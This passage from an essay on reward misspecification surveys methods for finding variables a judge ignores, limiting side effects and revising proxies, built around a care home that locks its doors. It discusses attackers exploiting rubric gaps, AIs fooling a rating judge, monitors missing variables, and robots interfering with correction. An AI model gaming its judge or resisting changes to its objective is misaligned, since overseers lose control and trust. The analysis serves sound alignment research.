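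Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They scored each reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated histories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one set of tests, the language model Gemini 3 read a realistic description of the goal and chose between the imagined cases. For an insulin goal that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward function that the model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For a goal that emphasized the cost of treatment and the risk of death, EARS scored 0.89 and the directly written function scored 0.79. EARS scored lower than the directly written function on one of the two traffic goals. Each score is an average of only three runs, and no people labelled any cases. Hatgis-Kessell and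 colleagues say it is still unclear whether people can sensibly judge imagined cases that might be physically impossible.

EARS can miss freedom even if the language models put it on the list. It prompts them for the range of values one would probably observe, and in a country where every care home is open, that range might contain only "yes". The models also keep only objectives they can measure with the available data, so a plan's effect on loneliness may never become a feature. The researchers tried varying everything in the raw data instead of using a list, but the results were substantially worse than with features the models had chosen.

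### Comparing answers and attacking the rubric

Developers who use a rubric can look for missing criteria in the answers a model writes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers during training and extracts new criteria from them. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct performed better when trained with either version of this method than with fixed rubrics written by people. The test rubrics contained none of the extracted criteria, so the models couldn't have scored higher just by learning to meet them.

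A comparison can yield a criterion about locked doors only if one of the plans locks them. If one plan in 10,000 does, eight pairs have about a 0.16% chance of including one. Repeating the comparisons during training helps, because an optimizer that starts to favour locked homes will make them more common. But the contrast disappears once nearly every plan locks the doors. The extracting model also has to recognize the locks as a fault. If it judges plans only on safety, it might add a criterion that rewards locked doors.

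*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that searches for gaps in a rubric before training starts. A language model writes a rubric for a question, and an attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while containing a serious fault. A separate model checks whether the answer gets full marks, and a quality judge checks whether the fault is real and serious. If both are true, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, but stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

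A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia would get full marks, so the fix is to add a check for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine collections of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing a complete answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to include a fault. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

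This method seems well suited to dormant variables. A model that ignores freedom when it rates a plan for safety might still propose locked doors when asked for a terrible plan that passes every safety check. The quality judge would then have to rate the locks as a serious fault. But the attacker, the quality judge and the repair model all used the same language model, which was Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in the main tests. If that model treats a harm as trivial, the quality judge will probably reject the attack, leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

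The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about unusual harms, because the test collections contain ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. When the attacks stop succeeding, the developers know only that this attacker has found no more weaknesses.

### Whether hiding criteria helps with unlisted ones

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but hide a random part of it at each training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria. All 16 answers to a question are still comparable because the program scores them on the same remaining criteria. A model that has found a shortcut for satisfying one criterion then no longer gets a reward for it at every step.

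Hiding criteria can't create a penalty for something the rubric omits. Suppose a rubric checks night staff, handrails, medication and whether residents wander into traffic. Two plans differ only in that one locks the doors, which prevents the wandering. If the program hides each criterion half the time, the locked plan wins on half the steps and ties on the rest, so training still favours it. Yang and colleagues show why this holds more generally. On average, hiding criteria shrinks every answer's advantage over its group by the same factor, and the training method then rescales the advantages anyway.

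Even so, hiding criteria improved scores on rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The table shows the average scores that a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave Qwen3-8B on those rubrics late in training.

| Criteria hidden in training | Medical score | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The likely reason is that the unlisted criteria also rewarded informative answers. Models trained on the full rubric drifted towards templates full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied the training judge but had little content. Hiding criteria slowed this drift, which protected other qualities the templates would have damaged. It would not protect residents' freedom in the same way, because the locked plan satisfies a listed criterion by taking that freedom away.

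Hiding criteria also gave only partial protection. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. In the medical tests, hiding about 60% of the criteria left the model slightly worse off than hiding none. Almost every setting had only one training run, and Yang and colleagues present their explanation of the benefit only as an intuition.

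### Flagging what the examples leave open

These methods address parts of an older problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares asked how a system could identify the dimensions about which its labelled examples contain little information. Taylor (2016) listed the same problem in a research agenda as "inductive ambiguity identification". A system that solved it would notify people whenever its training data left the right answer highly uncertain. Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* gives the example of a program that is meant to recognize tanks but could have learned to recognize the lighting in the photographs instead. The program should detect that both concepts fit the photographs and ask which one people meant.

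One way to find such ambiguities is to compare many models that all fit the examples and look for cases where they disagree. EARS chooses its questions this way. If it assumes raters make no mistakes, it considers every set of weights consistent with their answers so far. For each pair of cases, it finds the largest and smallest possible difference between the two scores. If every set of weights gives the same case the higher score, the question is useless. Otherwise, the size of the disagreement is the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

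Suppose the care-home company knows that each safety point is worth 1, but freedom could be worth anything from 0 to 100. Plans A and B in the original example both leave the doors open, so B scores 12 points higher than A whatever freedom is worth. But B's lead over plan C, which locks the doors, could be anything from −13 to 87, a disagreement of 100. EARS would therefore query this pair first, even though no locked home had appeared in the earlier comparisons.

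When EARS assumes that raters sometimes make mistakes, it instead trains a group of models and looks for pairs on which their predictions vary, an approach that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as common in earlier work. Such a group can miss a variable that all its members ignore, as the 25 care-home judges did when they agreed on the locked home. Developers could address this by training the models to disagree as much as possible about new plans while still fitting the old comparisons. One model might then give freedom a large weight and another none, which would show that the old comparisons don't determine its weight.

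It would also expose many ambiguities that nobody cares about. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and gets to whether people need brains long after its programmers have lost interest. Suppose 1,000 features are the same in every training example and 10 of them matter. A system that asks about them in random order needs, on average, 91 questions to reach the first one that matters and 910 to reach all 10. To ask in a better order, it needs some idea of what people value, which is what it was supposed to find out.

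Disagreement between models reveals only variables that at least one of the models can represent and use. People's choices sometimes offer a clue about the others. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a test on 80 raters. For each rater, the procedure kept every set of weights that fit up to eight of the rater's choices and gave each criterion at least 1% of the total weight. It also detects when no set of weights fits. In that case, the rater may have made a mistake, a weighted sum may be the wrong model, or the choice may have depended on something missing from the list. If the company lists only safety and a rater prefers an open home that scores 70 on safety to a locked one that scores 95, no positive weight on safety can explain the choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites work by Bobu and colleagues (2018 and 2020) on robots that flag human input their features can't explain.

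This clue doesn't require a list of candidate variables, but the rater still has to see a locked home. To show one, the company might include the optimizer's highest-scoring plans from a trial run in the comparisons.

### When the list has the same gaps as the judge

In most of these methods, a language model now chooses or filters the features, or writes the criteria. That makes long lists easy to produce, but the model may omit the same variables that the judge ignores. Suppose people value 100 things about a care home, the judge ignores 20 of them and the model's list omits 20. If the omissions are independent, the list will lack only about four of the variables the judge ignores, but if they are identical, it will lack all 20. Models from different companies often make the same errors, so a second model probably helps less than it would if its errors were independent.

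The gaps are unlikely to be identical, though, even if one model does both jobs, because the models Zhu and Lazar tested put more into their rubrics than into their analyses. A model's list can therefore recover some dormant variables, but not those the model doesn't represent at all. People can supply some of the missing ones, so a combined list should be better than one from either source alone.

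For a care home, the company could ask residents, relatives, night staff and inspectors to describe a home that is perfectly safe and still terrible to live in. Residents could also serve as the quality judge in a system like RubricArmor. They might object to a harm that a language model would dismiss as trivial, but only if the attacker had thought of it.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the variables a model leaves out of its list overlap with those it neglects when judging plans. Developers could do this with the matched plans proposed earlier for testing 60 variables. They would ask the model to list everything that matters in a care plan, then count how many of the variables that barely affect its scores are also missing from the list.

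## Limiting the harm from variables nobody has found

A list compiled by residents, night staff and a language model will probably still omit something. Some precautions don't depend on a complete list, because they restrict what the optimizer may change or how hard it may search. They all give up some good plans in exchange for protection against bad ones.

### Keeping everything else as it is

The most direct precaution is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the proxy doesn't count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added this rule to their model of shared resources. The robot must hold every ignored attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is true utility with the ignored attributes fixed at those values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can visit (their Proposition 2), so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

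This rule prevents the harm, but it can also prevent improvement. The recommendation system started at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the squares of the four attributes already added up to the limit of 100, with diversity and well-being accounting for 98. If both have to stay at 7, the system can't increase the sum of revenue and engagement, and true value stays at 16 instead of rising to 20. From (1, 1, 5, 5), which leaves 48 of the 100 unused, the same rule lets the system reach (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. So the rule prevents little improvement when there are idle resources, but a lot when raising one attribute requires lowering another.

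Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Almost any plan changes something. Hiring a night nurse, for example, adds a car to the car park and footsteps to the corridor. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact that could be used to penalize important changes without needing a list of them.

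*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalizing an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would be under a baseline, such as doing nothing. In the paper's basic definition, a situation n steps away has a reachability of γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a situation one step away has a reachability of 0.9, one ten steps away has 0.35, and an unreachable one has 0.

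This would discourage the care-home company from selling its garden, which it could not easily get back, even if nobody had thought to protect gardens. But the penalty for locking the doors would be close to zero, because staff can unlock them in seconds. Residents could lose years of freedom before anyone did so. The company would also be penalized for useful changes that are hard to reverse, like removing a wall to let wheelchairs through.

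*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Its rationale is that an agent that can still pursue arbitrary goals can often still pursue the correct one, which nobody has yet managed to specify. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the objective as

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)|) ÷ (Σ Qᵢ(a₀))

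Here Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it first took action a. The baseline action, a₀, is usually doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula uses absolute differences, the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them.

Suppose the company's planning system has three arbitrary auxiliary goals, with these invented values.

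| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Plan B: more night staff | Plan C: more night staff, locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep residents in the dining room | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep residents in the garden | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Paint every room green | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The differences from doing nothing add up to 1 for plan B and 7 for plan C, and the values for doing nothing add up to 20. Plan B raises safety by 12 points and plan C by 25, so their adjusted rewards are 12 − λ/20 and 25 − 7λ/20. Plan C wins if λ is below about 43, and doing nothing wins if λ is above 240. Between those values, the system chooses plan B, although nobody has told it that residents value freedom. Locking the doors gives the company more control over where residents are, which increases the penalty.

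If all three goals had concerned paint, plans B and C would have had the same penalty, and plan B could never have won. The choice of goals may matter less than this suggests, because *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious and effective behaviour. It also reports that versions of the method compared favourably with a reachability method. But these tests used gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares, and random goals can cover most of what happens there much more easily than in a care home.

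The penalty is also based on what the agent can do, and people may care about other things. A rude letter to a resident's family hurts them but has little effect on the company's future options, so the penalty would be small. A cheap new treatment for dementia would greatly expand what the company could achieve, so the penalty for developing it could be large.

Overman and Bayati adapted the method for language models by replacing each Q with a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe default. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the target.

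They avoid having to guess λ by adjusting it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and an action without one lowers it by 0.005. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run average loss at or below the target, even in an unpredictable or hostile environment. But the guarantee covers only recorded losses. If nobody counts locked doors as a violation, λ keeps falling while the company locks them.

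The overseers can also miss the same variable. A single overseer that scores only safety rates plan B 12 points above the present routine and plan C 25 points above it, so it penalizes the gain in safety but not the loss of freedom. If the planner also maximizes safety, the adjusted scores of plans B and C relative to the present routine are 12 × (1 − λ) and 25 × (1 − λ). The planner locks the doors (plan C) if λ is below 1 and changes nothing otherwise, so no value of λ leads it to choose plan B.

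### Distrusting weights that the examples never tested

The care-home judge gave freedom a weight near zero, but its examples contained no evidence for that weight or any other. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat such weights as unknown. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to find a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only dirt and grass when she writes the reward function, and it works well on both. The robot later encounters lava, which the function doesn't penalize. If the robot follows the function literally, it drives straight in.

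Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants in the environment she had in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour is good by her true standards:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the original environment)

A higher β means more confidence in Alice's skill. The robot uses this formula to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the rewards she might have meant. The original environment had no lava, so a heavy penalty for lava explains what she wrote as well as no penalty does. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start and plans a route that does well even under the worst plausible weights.

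In simulations on maps with 5% lava, robots that used this method avoided the lava far better than robots that followed the written reward, even when they had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. So a robot can be cautious about a variable nobody has named, as long as that variable affects its observations. The task became much harder when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program classified some of the lava as target. A judge that interprets "managed entrance" as an open door would have the same difficulty, because it wouldn't detect anything unusual.

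Caution also helps when two features have always moved together, as safety and company did. The floor-sensor plan could score as low as 1.5, while the night-staff plan is certain to score 4.0, so the night-staff plan is the better choice when plans are compared by their worst cases.

But the same rule fails for the locked home. Suppose the weight on safety is still 5 and the weight on freedom could be anything from 0 to 10. The open home has safety 0.8 and freedom 1, and the locked home has safety 0.95 and freedom 0.

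| Home | Lowest total score | Highest total score | Worst change from the open home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 4.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Locked | 4.75 | 4.75 | −9.25 |

If we compare the homes by their worst possible total scores, we still choose the locked home, by 4.75 to 4.0. It looks safe because its freedom is zero, so its score doesn't depend on the uncertain weight. If we instead compare them by the worst possible change from the open home, we reject the locked home, because locking the doors gains 0.75 for safety and could lose as much as 10 for freedom.

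The worst total is misleading because it depends on how the feature is defined. If the company recorded confinement instead of freedom, with 1 for a locked home and a weight from −10 to 0, the open home would always score 4.0 and the locked one could score as low as −5.25. The cautious choice would become the open home, though neither home had changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so cautious planning has to compare rewards with a reference point. If the open home is the reference point, the worst change from choosing the locked home is −9.25 under either definition.

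Averaging over the possible weights needs no baseline, and here it would also protect residents. With an average weight of 5 on freedom, the open home leads by 4.25. But this works only because the company already knows that freedom isn't bad. If the weight could be anything from −10 to 10, the average would be zero and the locked home would win by 0.75, even though its worst change would still be −9.25.

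Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three possible baselines: the starting state, the average features of the robot's behaviour in the original environment, and the other routes available. The average features worked best in a preliminary test, which they attribute to the similarity between the old and new maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

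The choice of baseline matters a lot in a home whose doors are already locked. If the baseline is the present state, unlocking the doors loses 0.75 for safety and gains between 0 and 10 for freedom. In the worst case freedom gains nothing and the net change is −0.75, so the cautious choice is to keep residents locked in. If the baseline is an ordinary open home, keeping the doors locked is the risky option, because it could lose up to 10 for freedom.

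Cautious planning also blocks good changes, because it treats every feature that never varied as dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar "giant pot of gold" as well as lava. If the weight on dogs might be anywhere from −10 to 10, a care home that has never had a dog would not get one, however much the residents might enjoy it. Trivial changes can also add up to a large apparent risk. A plan that alters 20 features nobody cares about, such as the colour of the light switches, could appear to risk 20 points if each weight might be anywhere from −1 to 1.

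A narrower range of weights would block fewer changes, but choosing it requires some idea of what people value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, which returns to the methods for finding missing variables. They also warn that their approach needs the set of possible rewards to include a good approximation to the true one. For example, if the robot could only score each square by a weighted sum of its red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would describe what Alice wants.

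### Taking short steps and revising the objective

A company can also correct its objective after seeing what the optimizer does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model so that a person observes the state of the world at regular intervals, then either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off.

This alone does not guarantee a gain, because a wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of an ignored attribute to gain a tiny amount of a counted one before the first check. By their Proposition 3, the best result the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the robot off immediately. The more encouraging results therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an ignored attribute only to free resources for the ones it counts.

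By Theorem 3, a proxy with room for only J attributes should include the J with the highest sensitivities, meaning those for which a little more of the shared resource would currently help people most. The proxy treats the other attributes as fixed at their present values. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from attributes where they help people less to ones where they help more.

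The guarantee no longer holds farther away, because the sensitivities change as resources move. By Proposition 4, repeated steps still give steady improvement if the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next check. For example, if the neighbourhood extends 1 unit in every direction and the robot moves at most 0.1 units a day, a check every ten days is enough. A robot that moves 100 times as fast needs a check every 2.4 hours.

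In the recommendation system, the designers would start by counting revenue and engagement, keep checking, and stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by combining regular checks with the rule against changing ignored attributes. In their Proposition 5, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each stage, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the system can first trade diversity for revenue to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and then trade well-being for engagement to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. When the proxy always contained revenue and engagement, the rule against changing ignored attributes left the system stuck at 16. In general, this procedure converges to the best state people can have, but it needs a robot that can hold attributes fixed and a person who knows which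 ones to trade.

All these results depend on someone watching the system who knows what now matters most. To apply Theorem 3, the designers of the recommendation system would still have to measure the two attributes they left out. But noticing a loss is often easier than predicting it. If residents complain on the first day the doors are locked, the care-home company can notice the loss of freedom even if nobody there had thought of it in advance.

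Watching works less well when the people affected can't complain or don't notice the loss, as with the imitation of a daughter's voice or the drug that removes the desire to go out. The watcher then needs some other sign that something is wrong.

Some changes also can't be made gradually. A door is either locked or not, so residents lose all 40 points at once. The company could still try the plan in one wing for a week, which would limit how many people suffered and for how long, but it couldn't use such a trial for a plan that might kill people.

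The checks may also need to be frequent, because in the repeated medical experiment more than half of the decline in appropriateness came within the first 50 training steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

### Not searching for the highest score

Alex Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, argued in 2022 against building an AI whose aim is to find plans that a judge rates as highly as possible. He argued that such an AI optimizes the rating, and improves the thing being rated only as far as that raises the rating. Any plan that fools the judge into giving a very high score therefore fully meets the AI's aim.

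Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, and in the other, about working hard. The first boy would benefit from fooling her, so he has a reason to look for ways to do it. The second may misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself.

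If Christiano's Arthur, who takes the action Hugh would rate highest, can choose from a wide range of actions, Turner's objection applies to him too. Turner thought the danger of fooling the rater was fairly small when there are only a few simple actions. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge able to withstand an AI as intelligent as the one searching for its errors. He thought that using more judges or a cleverer one would not fix the basic problem, because the designer would still be running a search that works against the judge.

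His alternative was an AI that directly values the things people want. It could still compare a few plans and choose the one that seems best, as people do, but it would not treat a high rating as the goal. It would also avoid lines of thought that it expected to mislead it.

Critics asked how anyone would give an AI those values without making the same mistakes. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the AI for producing it, the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. It will then pursue them as determinedly as another AI pursues high ratings. One critic added that a judge only has to be good enough that the particular AI it judges can't exploit its errors. A judge that examined all the reasoning behind a plan would be harder to fool than one that read only the finished plan.

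Turner answered that values tolerate errors better than judges do. A person whose love for their mother is imperfect or varies from day to day still treats her well, whereas a search over every possible plan can fail if just one plan has a badly inflated score. The critic agreed that losing part of a value wouldn't necessarily be disastrous, but thought learning the wrong value could be. They didn't settle which kind of AI would be easier to make safe.

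Turner's argument applies most clearly to a judge that gets facts wrong. An AI whose goal is residents' freedom has no reason to describe locked doors as a "managed entrance", but one whose goal is a high rating does. The argument is weaker when the judge omits a variable altogether. An AI that directly values only residents' safety will lock the doors without deceiving anyone. If it learned its values from people who had only compared open homes, those values could omit freedom for the same reason the judge does.

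Searching less is the part of his advice that a care-home company can most easily follow. For example, it could take the first plan that scores at least 80 instead of the best of 100,000. Suppose one proposed plan in 10,000 locks the doors, and all of those plans score at least 80, as do 10% of the plans that leave the doors open. The first plan to reach 80 then has about a 0.1% chance of locking the doors. If the company instead keeps the highest-scoring of 100,000 plans, and the plans that lock the doors score highest, it will almost certainly choose one of them.

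The company would give up some safety for this protection, since the first plan to pass will rarely be the best one that leaves the doors open. The protection also depends mostly on whatever proposes the plans. If half of the proposed plans locked the doors, the first to pass would lock them about 91% of the time. Critics of Turner's argument made a similar point, that considering only a few plans doesn't make an AI safe unless there is reason to trust how it generates them.
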